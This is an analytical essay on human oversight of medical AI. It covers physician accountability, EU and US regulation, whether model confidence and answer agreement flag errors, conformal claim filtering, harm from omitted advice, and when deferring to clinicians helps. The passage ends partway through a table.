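The main objection to keeping a physician responsible is that if she can't detect the model's errors, her signature doesn't protect patients and she takes the blame when they are harmed. Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* describes a preprint, not yet peer-reviewed, in which only 2 of 225 physicians noticed that someone had manipulated the AI advice they were given.

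The physician's signature may also reassure people without good reason. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* reports polling in which more adults were open to AI in health care if a human did a final review. And physicians may become worse at reviewing. In an AMA survey (2026), 81% of physicians used AI in their practices and 88% were concerned about losing skills.

Parsons and Rodman reply that they always meant more than a signature. In their view, a clinician owns a decision only if she still reasons about it and has a stake in how it turns out. The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) adds that the profession must preserve the independent expertise that oversight depends on, which makes ownership partly a matter of training.

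The reply implies that physicians should not have to sign off on every decision. A physician who has to approve 300 answers in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. If only 30 reach her, she has 16 minutes for each, enough to read the record and perhaps talk to the patient. The view is therefore most practical when it reserves a limited set of decisions for physicians and makes somebody else responsible for the rest.

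Even a physician who thinks hard about a case may do worse than the model. Parsons and Rodman hold that responsibility can't pass to AI however accurate its diagnoses become, so they would have to accept some additional errors to keep physicians accountable. Accepting those errors is easier to defend for a choice like Marcus's than for reading a scan, where the physician's error could mean a missed cancer.

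### What the law requires

In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong), override its output and stop the system. The article does not require a doctor to approve every medical answer, so a system that defers selectively could comply. These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, which includes emergency patient triage, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including many medical devices.

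The United States has no comparable federal rule for medical AI as a whole. The Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI TaskForce SummaryReport and Recommendations 2026* (2026) notes that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI-enabled medical devices, but many other tools, including some that support clinical decisions, fall outside its authority. In August 2026, Axios reported that the FDA had raised the possibility of assessing devices based on generative AI much as physicians are assessed. The Trump administration wants Congress to override state AI laws that it considers too burdensome, though KFF thinks broad preemption is less likely with Democrats controlling Congress from January 2027.

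Most of the binding rules on human review therefore come from the states, and they usually apply to specific types of decision. According to KFF, eight states passed laws in 2026 that limit health insurers' ability to rely solely on AI to deny or reduce coverage, and at least five restricted AI in mental health care, generally by requiring a licensed person to provide therapy. Pierce describes a 2025 Texas law that bars insurers from using AI to decide, even partly, that care is medically unnecessary. The law applies only to refusals, so whether a human must decide depends on which answer would hurt the patient, regardless of how confident the software is.

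From 1 January 2027, California's Assembly Bill 1979 will require clinics and hospitals to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment when AI informs care (Sheppard, *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy*, 2026). It will also forbid them to let AI independently perform clinical functions that the law reserves for licensed professionals. If making a diagnosis is such a function, a clinic that let a model release diagnoses without review would break this rule even if the model made fewer errors than the clinic's doctors.

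Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom vetoed a companion bill that dealt with protection for clinicians who override such software and with responsibility when they don't. California clinicians will therefore have a right to independent judgment, but not the specific protection that the AMA wants for using it. Nationally, the Federation of State Medical Boards began work in October on recommendations for AI that diagnoses or prescribes with little or no direct physician supervision. The recommendations will not be binding, but state boards and legislators could use them to write binding rules.

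## Whether a model's uncertainty marks its mistakes

A confidence threshold sends a wrong answer to a clinician only if the model's confidence in it is low. Some wrong answers come from guessing, and these tend to change when the model answers again. A model that guessed at random among four options would give the same answer eight times in a row only about once in 16,000 tries. Other wrong answers come from a misconception learned in training, such as an outdated dose that many web pages repeat. The model then gives the same wrong dose every time, with a high token probability and, if asked, a high stated confidence. Agreement among repeated answers rules out guessing, but it doesn't show whether the model learned a fact or a misconception.

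### Eight identical wrong answers

*Unanimously Wrong* measured how often this happens. The study used an existing system in which a language model answers each question eight times. If the answers differ, the system searches medical texts for evidence on the disputed point, gives it to the model, and has the model answer eight more times. This repeats until all eight answers agree or eight rounds have passed. The main model was Qwen3-8B, and the questions were multiple-choice.

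On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, the model's first eight answers were unanimous for 746 questions, or 59% of the total. The unanimous answer was wrong for 100 of these (13%). On two other question sets, 18% and 22% of unanimous answers were wrong. On expert-level questions, 79% were wrong, although the model was unanimous on only 29% of those questions.

Disagreement among the model's answers was still a useful warning. On MedQA, the error rate rose from 13% when its answers agreed at once to 58% when agreement took four rounds. Deferring the contested questions would catch many errors, but no threshold on agreement could pick out the 100 errors on which the answers were unanimous.

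The study's method, ProbeGuard, combines 34 features of the system's log into a process score, including how often the leading answer changed and how long a minority answer persisted. Two further probes apply only to unanimous answers. The table gives the AUROC of several scores on MedQA. Scores based on votes can't rank unanimous answers because they are the same for all of them.

| Score | All questions | Unanimous answers only |
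|---|---|---|
| Agreement in the final round | 0.512 | 0.5 |
| Spread of the sampled answers | 0.681 | 0.5 |
| Stated confidence | 0.585 | 0.599 |
| Token probability of the whole response | 0.400 | 0.680 |
| ProbeGuard's process score | 0.696 | – |
| ProbeGuard's two probes combined | – | 0.685 |
| Two probes plus token probability | – | 0.730 |

The study's main comparison, 0.696 for the process score against 0.512 for final agreement, makes the process score look better than it is. Final agreement is almost useless by design, because the system keeps going until the answers agree and, from the second round, prompts the model to converge. The spread of the sampled answers is a fairer baseline. It scores 0.681, so the process score's 34 features add very little across all questions. The probes matter more, because they give some information even when all the votes agree.

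### Testing a unanimous answer

One probe checks whether a model's reasons agree as well as its answers. The idea is that eight explanations based on knowledge should cite the same mechanism, while a model repeating a misconception may give a new justification each time. ProbeGuard takes the concluding claim from each explanation and uses a second model to estimate how strongly each claim in a pair implies the other. The score is the weaker of the two estimates, averaged over all 28 pairs. It separated right from wrong unanimous answers with an AUROC of only 0.587, little better than chance (0.5).

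The other probe tests the answer against opposing evidence. The model writes search queries that could support a different option, the system retrieves documents, and the model answers eight more times using them. If most of the new answers differ from the original, it counts as flipped. Across the three main question sets, 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong unanimous answers flipped, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones. The documents seem to cause the difference. Telling the model to play devil's advocate without giving it documents flipped none of the 746 MedQA answers, and irrelevant documents flipped only 1% of the wrong ones.

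If a model changes its answer when shown counter-evidence, that is a good reason to call a clinician, but the model keeps most of its wrong answers. In a version with neutral instructions, counter-evidence changed 12 of 100 wrong MedQA answers (12.0%) and about 23 of 646 right ones (3.6%). When the model changed its answer, the original was therefore wrong about a third of the time, compared with 13% for unanimous answers in general.

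Token probability flagged mistakes among the unanimous answers about as well as the two probes together. It takes no extra time to obtain, while the counter-evidence probe takes a median of 114 seconds per question. But token probability did worse than chance across all questions, so a hospital could use it only after separating out the unanimous answers.

ProbeGuard then uses Learn then Test, the procedure for certifying an error rate, to set separate thresholds for unanimous and contested questions. With a 15% error budget, it released 55% of the unanimous MedQA answers, which covered about 32% of all MedQA questions, and 9.0% of the released answers were wrong. At these rates, ProbeGuard would release about 413 of the 746 unanimous answers and withhold 333. The withheld answers would include about 63 of the 100 errors and 270 correct answers that a clinician would have to work through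 again.

The method catches more than half of the errors that agreement misses, but with a large trade-off, and a 9% error rate is still high for answers that nobody checks. A larger calibration set allowed a 10% error budget for the first time, but ProbeGuard then released only 22% of the unanimous answers, and 6.5% of those released were wrong. A hospital would need labelled questions from its own mix of cases, because the procedure could not certify any threshold when two of the question sets were pooled.

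All three models in the study have about 8 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models. A better model should have fewer misconceptions, and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, which its developers trained for medical reasoning, was wrong in only 6.2% of its unanimous MedQA answers, less than half of Qwen's rate. Its remaining errors were no easier to find, though, because counter-evidence flipped 15.4% of them. Results from larger models answer only part of the question. Boie and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were better calibrated on average than older models, but a model with low average calibration error can still make a small number of confident mistakes.

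### When a needed fact is missing

A model can also be confidently wrong because the question leaves out information the model needs. These errors should be easier to prevent than those caused by misconceptions, because the omission can be detected from the question itself.

Machcha and colleagues tested this with four versions of each exam question: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one with key details removed, and one with both changes. They measured uncertainty by the length of a conformal list. Adding the option to abstain lengthened the lists in most models. Removing key details had a much smaller effect, even though the question may then have no single right answer.

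Part of that difference may be mechanical, since an extra option gives the list one more item to include. But it is hard to dismiss the small effect of removing key facts. These models' uncertainty depended more on the form of the question than on whether it could be answered. Larger models and more elaborate prompts improved this little.

*When Confidence Fails* (2026) also found that five models often stayed highly confident when clinical information was missing. The problem was worst in the open-weight models, which anyone can download. Wording the prompt to emphasise uncertainty did not help much.

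*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that training models to reason before they answer reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where it made the models more accurate. The study tested 20 models on 20 data sets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, and could compare two of the reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. On MediQ, a set of medical questions with incomplete patient information, the models almost never abstained when they should have. The tested models, which include GPT-4o and o1, are now old, so the results show a risk of reasoning training rather than the current state of medical AI.

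Kirichenko and colleagues found that the reasoning text often expressed uncertainty, and did so more than the final answers, which were still definite and sometimes relied on facts the model had invented to fill the gap. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain when it can't. If that is right, a score taken from the model's activations or its reasoning text could catch errors that stated confidence misses.

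Instructions can change the behaviour too. A system prompt listing when to abstain made the models in *AbstentionBench* abstain more often, without many more unnecessary refusals. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes BODHI, a framework meant to make models hedge and ask for context. BODHI raised one model's rate of asking an appropriate clarifying question from under 8% to 97%, and another's from zero to about 74%. The developers have tested it only on written cases.

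None of this shows that the same methods would work for misconceptions. A model can detect that a question about a drug dose doesn't give the patient's weight. But if it learned the wrong dose, the question has no gap to detect, and the model's activations may be much the same as when it is right. *Unanimously Wrong* could change such answers only by using outside documents, and even that usually failed.

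### Confidence that depends on the answer

When a model reads images, its confidence score can seem to separate wrong answers from right ones when it mostly reflects which answer the model gave. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 3,888 single slices from brain MRI scans. About 1,200 slices came from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and the rest came from healthy volunteers. The models answered whether each slice showed a tumour or gross abnormality and gave a confidence from 0 to 100.

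The researchers then tried every threshold on the glioma patients' slices and picked the best one after seeing the results, which favours the models. No threshold released a set of answers with an error rate of 5% or less for any of the eight models. With a 10% limit, Gemma-4-12B could release answers for 24% of the slices, and each of the other models for at most 2.5%. Recalibration would not change these figures, because it rescales the confidence scores without changing their order.

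A high confidence score from Gemma meant little more than that the model had answered "yes". Across both groups of people, its average confidence was 0.969 when it correctly reported an abnormality and 0.970 when it reported one that wasn't there. For "no" answers the average was 0.905, whether they were right or wrong.

Higher confidence went with correct answers in the glioma patients but with errors in the healthy volunteers. In the glioma patients, 70% of slices were abnormal, and 83% of Gemma's "yes" answers were right, compared with fewer than half of its "no" answers. In the healthy volunteers, every "yes" was wrong. With a 20% error limit in the glioma patients, accepting every "yes" regardless of confidence released 52% of the slices, slightly better than the 48% released by the best confidence threshold.

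The models missed small lesions most often, and their confidence did not reflect this either. Qwen3.6-27B found the largest lesions nearly twice as often as the smallest, but its average confidence was only slightly higher for the largest (0.96) than for the smallest (0.95).

The reference labels came from outlines that annotators had drawn using several types of scan, and an outlined lesion may not be visible on the one slice that the model saw. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues repeated the test for four models with only large lesions and slices far from any outline, and again no threshold met the 5% limit. A larger limitation is that these models were poor at the task. The best got about 66% right when normal and abnormal slices counted equally. The study is good evidence against using a weak model's stated confidence to decide what to release, but it is less informative about models that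 read scans well.

### Rare conditions and early diagnoses

A model's confident errors can be concentrated in one disease even when its overall figures look good. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) studied small classifiers, not language models, that predict which of 25 conditions an intensive care patient has. Their main classifier, MedFuse, combines health records with chest X-rays. Its average calibration error was about 2 percentage points, but the error was 49 points among patients who had the condition being predicted.

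A gap like this can appear even when a model is perfectly calibrated. The model that predicted recovery with 95% confidence for 100 patients with the same reassuring chart had no calibration error, but its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 95 points for the five who were getting worse. The 49-point gap is therefore partly a result of rarity and doesn't prove that MedFuse's probabilities are faulty, though the cause makes no difference to patients whose condition a model confidently misses.

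Lechuga López and colleagues provide more direct evidence. When they withheld the classifier's uncertain predictions, its AUROC fell from 0.739 on all patients to an average of 0.705 over the range of thresholds. This AUROC measures how well the classifier ranks patients with a condition above those without it, not how well its confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It should have risen if uncertainty marked mistakes. The decline was worst for conditions with large errors among the patients who had them. Some of it may come from the changing mix of patients, since strict thresholds left very few with the condition. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the average to 0.764, but the gains varied widely between conditions and were rarely statistically significant.

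A model may also do well on a finished case and badly at the start of one. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 written cases that revealed information step by step. The models did best at naming the final diagnosis and worst at the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the early findings. They often failed on more than 80% of the differential diagnosis questions.

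The 80% failure rate makes the models look worse than they were, because an answer counted as a failure if it left out a single correct option or included a wrong one. Across all stages, the models answered between 81% and 90% of questions correctly. Rao and colleagues also left the optional reasoning settings off. They interpret the results as a sign that the models settled too early on one diagnosis, but they didn't record confidence scores, so the study can't show whether the models were highly confident when they failed. It does show that a threshold chosen using final diagnoses could be far too lenient for questions asked when a patient has just arrived.

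### The errors nobody sees

A hospital that reviews only deferred cases can't find out how many of its model's confident answers are wrong. Suppose a model handles 10,000 questions a month, answers 8,000 itself and defers 2,000 to clinicians. The clinicians' records of those 2,000 would look the same whether the other 8,000 contained 80 errors or 800. Some patients would get worse because of these errors, but often only after a delay, and perhaps no one would connect the harm to the model's answer.

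The figures the hospital does have could improve as the model gets worse. An update that gave the model a new misconception might make it confident about 500 questions that it used to defer. The deferral rate would fall from 20% to 15% and clinicians would have less work, which a manager could easily mistake for progress.

Having someone check a random sample of the released answers can reveal errors that the model did not flag as uncertain. If a share r of the released answers is wrong, the chance that a sample of n contains no errors is (1 − r)^n. At an error rate of 1%, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one error, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. The same chance requires only 59 answers at an error rate of 5%, but about 3,000 at a rate of 0.1%.

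If an audit of 300 answers finds no errors, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below 1%. If it finds one, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.01% and 1.8%, so the hospital would have to audit more answers before deciding whether the model is within its error limit. Auditing 300 of the 8,000 answers returns less than 4% of the model's cases to clinicians. At ten minutes each, the audit would take 50 hours a month.

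A sample from all released answers can miss a problem in a small group. Suppose one patient in 100 has a rare condition and the model confidently misses half of these cases. That adds only 0.5 percentage points to the overall error rate. A sample of 300 answers has a 78% chance of including at least one such miss, but a single error would not reveal the pattern. For conditions where a miss is dangerous, the hospital should therefore also check what the model told patients who turned out to have the condition.

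The hospital can use probes to direct extra audits to where errors are likely. In the MedQA example, checking the 35 or so unanimous answers that flipped would find 12 errors, while checking 35 unanimous answers at random would find about 5. But the flipped answers are not typical of the rest, so the hospital would still need the random sample to estimate the error rate.

The auditor should answer the question before seeing the model's answer, to avoid simply agreeing with it. An auditor who is less accurate than the model will also mark some of its right answers as wrong, which is a harder problem. Still, an audit is the only one of these methods that doesn't depend on a sign of uncertainty from the model.

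### What would settle the question

Better calibration alone would not show that a model can flag its own mistakes. *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) trained a medical image model to give a probability for each possible answer instead of writing its answer as text. This reduced a measure of miscalibration by a factor of 9 to 126 in three of four kinds of task, compared with a text-writing version of the same model, at similar accuracy. Some of the gain may come from the more detailed training signal that the new version received. The flat score in the table of ten questions also showed that even a perfect result on that measure would not be enough.

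In a convincing test, researchers would have a leading model answer several thousand new clinical cases with diagnoses confirmed by later tests or follow-up. They would select the answers that existing methods would release, those with both high stated confidence and high agreement, and check whether any other score, such as one based on activations or counter-evidence, could find the errors among them. They would have to set the threshold for that score beforehand, using separate cases.

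Suppose 5,000 answers pass the usual checks and 150 of them (3%) are wrong. If a new score withheld 500 answers and caught 135 of the errors, only 15 would remain among the 4,500 released, an error rate of 0.3%. That would be strong evidence that better estimates can close most of the gap, at least for that model and kind of case. Withholding 500 answers at random would catch about 15 errors and leave the rate at 3%. If the best available scores did little better than that, the model's remaining mistakes would be indistinguishable from its right answers, and no threshold would single them out for a clinician.

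ProbeGuard's result on small models falls between the two. It caught about 63% of the unanimous errors, but only by withholding 42% of the right answers.

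## Whether a model can withhold only the doubtful part of an answer

Releasing or withholding a whole answer makes sense when the answer is one letter on a multiple-choice test, but a model asked how to treat a patient may write ten statements, some much more reliable than others. If each statement independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With one score for the whole answer, a hospital must either defer a mostly correct answer to a clinician or release one with about a 40% chance of containing an error.

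Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, compared rejecting whole summaries of medical records with flagging single sentences. They allowed at most 15% of summaries to get through with an unflagged, unsupported sentence. Rules that rejected whole summaries met this limit but discarded 28% to 84% of summaries, including many with no unsupported sentences. Rules that flagged single sentences met the same limit by flagging 8% to 24% of sentences.

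### Splitting and scoring

A language model first breaks the answer into short claims that make sense on their own. For example, "Take it twice a day" has to become "Take nitrofurantoin twice a day" before anyone can check it. Each claim then gets a score.

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, got their best results by having GPT-4 write five more answers to the same question and counting how many contained the claim. Another method checks the claim against a source. In Bedi and colleagues' system, a small model judges five times whether the patient's record supports a sentence, and the score is the average of the five judgments. This works well for summaries, but for an open question the system must first find a suitable source.

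The system can also prompt the model to rate its confidence in each claim, but this is risky with images. *HalluCXR* (2026) found that five of six leading image-reading models invented abnormalities on a normal chest X-ray while reporting near-perfect confidence.

The last step is to remove, soften or flag the claims with low scores. Softening a claim means making it less specific so that it is more likely to be true. For example, an answer could name the state where Abraham Lincoln was born instead of the town. Adding a word like "possibly" is less useful because radiologists differ widely in how they interpret such phrases, according to *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025).

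### Conformal factuality

Mohri and Hashimoto's method, conformal factuality, chooses the cut-off for removing claims. It applies split conformal prediction, the method that produced lists of diagnoses, to the claims in an answer. For example, a hospital might have 99 answers whose claims people have already checked, and want 90% of filtered answers to contain no false claims.

1. For each checked answer, find the lowest cut-off that removes every false claim. Say an answer has claims scoring 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and only the one at 0.6 is false. The cut-off must be 0.6, which also removes the true claim at 0.4. An answer with no false claims needs a cut-off of 0.
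2. Sort the 99 cut-offs and take the 90th smallest. Say it is 0.7. (With n answers and an allowed failure rate of α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.)
3. In each new answer, remove every claim that scores 0.7 or less.

The guarantee follows from exchangeability, as it does for the lists of diagnoses. It holds even when the scores are bad, but bad scores raise the cut-off, which removes more true claims.

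Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three data sets, none of them medical. For short biographies, the method raised the share of answers with no false claims from about 30% to 80% by removing about half of the claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, it raised the share from 78% to 93% by removing about a quarter of the claims. The samples were small, and the share of error-free answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across random splits of the data.

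An answer with no claims left counts as correct because it contains nothing false. This matters a lot when the target is strict. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that answered general-knowledge questions using documents it had looked up.

| Target | Answers with any claims left | Claims kept | Non-empty answers with every claim supported |
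|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 81% | 67% | 77% |
| 90% | 61% | 41% | 85% |
| 95% | 21% | 11% | 89% |

At the 90% target, 39% of the answers were empty and counted as successes. Of the other 61%, only 85% were fully supported. The method met its target, with a combined success rate of about 91% (0.39 + 0.61 × 0.85), but someone who received an actual answer had a 15% chance of reading an unsupported claim. When the target rose from 80% to 95%, the share of surviving claims that were supported fell from 90% to 87%.

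Newer models have the same problem. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026), between 17% and 60% of answers had any content left at a 95% target, depending on the model and the questions. GPT-6 Luna had the lowest percentage.

### Medical questions

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, tried to fix two weaknesses of conformal factuality. One is that its guarantee holds only on average across questions. When they filtered biographies with a single cut-off, errors were more common for obscure people than for famous ones.

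Their solution is to vary the cut-off by question. They use quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile (here the 90th) from features such as the length of the question and answer, the average claim score and the data set the question came from. If the features include group labels, such as medical specialties, the 90% guarantee holds within each group. It doesn't hold for each individual question, because that would require strong assumptions about the data.

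The filter's other weakness is that it removes too much. Cherian and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to several thousand health questions from MedLFQA. At a 90% target, scoring claims by agreement kept only 24% of them. The researchers then combined four scores, including agreement and the model's own rating of each claim, and trained the weights to keep as many claims as possible, which raised the share to 39%.

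They also tried fixing the amount of text kept instead of the target probability. For each question, the system picked a probability low enough to keep at least 70% of the claims in most answers, and reported it to the reader. When the question was how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% target removed nearly all of the answer, while a 63% target kept nearly all of it. The reported probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and were well calibrated.

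The 63% label is accurate but hard to use, because more than a third of the answers that carry it contain at least one false claim, and a patient can't tell from the label which claim to doubt. "False" is also defined loosely here. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged whether a reference answer supported each claim, so a correct claim could count as false because the reference answer didn't mention it. Only 201 of the questions had what the researchers call gold-standard answers from physicians.

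*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) uses a more lenient target for medical questions, the false discovery rate, which here is the expected share of false claims among those kept. This means a long answer can be acceptable even with one error. But the target doesn't account for which true claims the filter removed.

### Radiology reports

Filtering has also removed useful content from radiology reports. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) trained a model to state its confidence in each sentence of a report, which cut sentence-level calibration error by about 40%. Keeping only the highest-confidence sentences made the remaining text more accurate, but the report as a whole did much worse on GREEN, an automatic score that counts clinically significant errors. The score fell from 0.262 to 0.097, which the paper attributes to losing uncertain findings that may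 have been correct.

The choice of GREEN makes this result more credible. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 automatic measures with the judgments of radiologists who had checked 970 generated reports against the X-rays. GREEN had the strongest correlation with those judgments, at 0.70. CheXbert, which earlier conformal methods used to decide whether a report was acceptable, had no positive correlation.

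CheXbert counts a missed collapsed lung and an invented minor bone change as one error each. It can also penalise a correct finding that the original radiologist left out. The radiologists in the study found 30 of the 97 original reports unacceptable. A conformal guarantee limits only the errors that its measure counts, so a filter calibrated on CheXbert could meet its target and still let through reports that a radiologist would reject.

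### A true answer that is more dangerous

Suppose someone asks a model how to take nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic for bladder infections. The model makes five claims, all true. The invented scores below show how many of five further answers contained each claim.

| Claim | Score | Kept at a cut-off of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrofurantoin treats bladder infections | 1.0 | yes |
| The usual dose of the slow-release capsule is 100 mg twice a day | 1.0 | yes |
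| The usual course is five days | 0.8 | yes |
| Take it with food | 0.8 | yes |
| People with severe kidney disease should not take it | 0.4 | no |

The filtered answer contains four true claims, so it counts as a success under conformal factuality. But for a reader with severe kidney disease, it is more dangerous than the original answer or no answer, because it gives a dose and no warning. The drug may not clear their infection, and it can build up in the body and damage nerves.

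Agreement counts how often a claim appears, so a warning that appears in only two of five answers scores 0.4 even if the other three don't contradict it. The low score doesn't mean that the model is uncertain about the warning. A filter based on agreement will tend to remove whatever the model often omits. Asking the model directly whether the warning is true, or checking it against the drug's label, would avoid this particular error.

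*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) presents a method meant to keep claims that are coherent together as well as true. This could keep a fact that a later claim depends on, but it probably wouldn't keep the kidney warning, since the dose makes sense without it.

Cherian and colleagues' method can also limit harms other than false claims, but only if an empty answer causes no harm and removing a claim never increases harm. Giving an empty answer to a patient who needs urgent advice would break the first condition, and removing the kidney warning breaks the second. So a hospital can't account for omissions just by adding them to the list of errors and recalibrating the same filter.

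### Harm from what an answer leaves out

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured how often models' advice could harm patients through what it recommends or leaves out. They used 100 cases based on real requests for advice from primary care doctors to specialists at Stanford. For each case they listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take, 4,249 in all, and three physicians rated each one. An action could be harmful to take, such as prescribing a dangerous drug, or harmful to omit, such as ordering a critical test.

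In a study of 20 language models and four clinical AI tools, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. (An earlier version of the study, which *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* cites, tested 31 models and had a maximum of 22.2%.) Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

This limits how much filtering can help, because a filter can remove a harmful recommendation but can't add a missing one. Suppose a set of answers contains 100 severe errors, of which 80 are omissions and 20 are harmful recommendations, along with 900 correct recommendations that would be severe errors to omit. A good filter removes 15 of the 20 harmful recommendations. If it also removes 5% of the 900 correct ones, it creates 45 new omissions, and the total rises from 100 severe errors to 130. The filter reduces the total only if it removes fewer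 than 15 of the 900, or under 2%. The filters in Cherian and colleagues' tests removed at least 61% of all claims at a 90% target, though many of those claims were false or unimportant.

Wu and colleagues also scored a policy of doing nothing, which had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than any model they scored. An empty answer counts as correct under conformal factuality, but by this measure it is the worst answer unless a clinician then takes over the question.

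The 80% figure probably overstates how often models omit something vital. The automatic grader was strict, and often counted an action as omitted if the answer implied it without stating it. Many omissions were about counselling and follow-up, which a doctor reading the advice might supply herself. The harm is also potential, assessed on the assumption that someone follows the advice as a complete plan.

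*IatroBench* (2026) found the same imbalance with a different test. On its harm scale, six models averaged between 0.79 and 2.28 for omissions and no more than 0.61 for harmful recommendations. GPT-5.2 scored 1.13 for omissions and 0.09 for harmful recommendations. Opus assigned the scores and was also one of the models tested, so they are weaker evidence than ratings by physicians.

### A different threshold for each kind of claim

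A better filter would compare the harm of keeping a false claim, K, with the harm of removing a true one, R. If a claim has probability p of being true, keeping it has an expected harm of (1 − p)K and removing it has an expected harm of pR. The filter should keep the claim when p is greater than K/(K + R).

Wu and colleagues weight mild, moderate and severe harms as 1, 8 and 24. They chose these weights because the resulting model rankings were stable, so the weights don't measure harm, but they are good enough for an illustration. A false kidney warning does mild harm, perhaps an unnecessary blood test, while removing a true one could do severe harm, so the filter should keep the warning if its probability of being true is above 1/25, or 4%. A wrong dose could do severe harm, while leaving out the right one does only mild harm if a pharmacist can supply it, so the filter should keep a dose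 only if its probability of being right is above 24/25, or 96%.

A single cut-off can't serve both. The rule also requires probabilities, and a score of 0.4 from counting mentions is not a probability. The rule treats each claim separately, although removing the dose along with the warning would be much safer than removing the warning alone.

### Sending the doubtful claim to a clinician

A system can flag a doubtful claim for a clinician instead of printing or deleting it. In the nitrofurantoin example, the system could hold back the dose, ask a pharmacist about the kidney warning, and release both once she has answered. Deferring part of an answer in this way keeps true but doubtful claims available to someone who can check them.

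Bedi and colleagues' system marks in red the sentences in a medical record summary that the record may not support. It marks in blue the important sentences in the record that seem to be missing from the summary. The system caught 83% to 95% of the unsupported sentences. For omissions, Bedi and colleagues use Learn then Test, which remains valid even if removing text sometimes increases harm. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) describes a similar method, which guarantees that a summary keeps a chosen share of the important content. Both methods need the full source text to compare with the summary. An answer to an open medical question has no such text, so missing content is much harder to detect.

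The blue flags can also be too numerous to help. On short records, the system flagged 26% to 29% of the source sentences. On the longest records, which averaged 358 sentences, it flagged 66%, or about 236 sentences for a clinician to read.

In a small trial, three clinicians did 75 reviews, about half of them with flags. A review took 11.3 minutes with flags and 11.4 without. The share of missing facts marked by either the clinician or the system rose from 50% without flags to 79% with them, but this counts flags that the clinician ignored. The share that clinicians marked themselves rose only from 50% to 60%, which could be due to chance. Clinicians also corrected unsupported sentences at similar rates whether or not the system had flagged them. No clinician scored the final summaries. The trial suggests that flags don't slow reviewers down, but it doesn't show that they improve the summaries.

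Those clinicians were reviewing every summary anyway, whereas selective deferral is meant to let most answers through without review. That is difficult with long answers. If each claim has a 10% chance of being flagged, independently of the others, then 65% of ten-claim answers have at least one flag. Suppose a clinician needs four minutes to read the patient's record and one minute to check each flagged claim. Averaged over all answers, this takes 3.6 minutes per answer, compared with 4.2 minutes if 30% of the answers are deferred whole and all ten claims in each are checked. Most of the time goes to understanding the case, so asking about one claim saves less time than it seems to.

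Clinicians may also leave out claims that should have stayed. Wu and colleagues ran a randomized study in which 101 generalist physicians wrote plans for six cases each, some with help from GPT-5.4. The help improved their plans, but they often left out the model's appropriate recommendations. Plans that included all of its recommendations would have scored higher than those the physicians wrote with or without its help. A hospital that sends doubtful claims to clinicians should therefore check which ones they reject, because clinicians can remove true warnings just as a filter can.

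## Whether clinicians are right where the model is wrong

Handing a case to a clinician helps only if she gets it right when the model would have got it wrong, and it does harm if the reverse is true. Otherwise, the handover adds work without changing whether the answer is correct.

Researchers can count these outcomes by having a model and a human answer the same cases separately. The **gain share** is the share of cases that the human gets right and the model gets wrong. The **loss share** is the share that the model gets right and the human gets wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) calls them "opportunity" and "risk". The break-even rule for deferral requires the gain share to be larger than the loss share among the deferred cases.

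### What a perfect choice could gain

A perfect chooser would pick the right answer whenever the model or the human has it. The model's accuracy is the share of cases that both get right plus the loss share, where only the model is right. The human's accuracy is the share that both get right plus the gain share, where only the human is right. The perfect chooser's accuracy is the sum of all three shares, so it beats the model by the gain share and the human by the loss share. Its margin over the better of the two is therefore the smaller of the gain and loss shares.

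The table gives the shares for different numbers of errors in common, again using the model that gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and the clinician who gets 800.

| Cases both get wrong | Only the clinician right (gain) | Only the model right (loss) | Right with a perfect choice |
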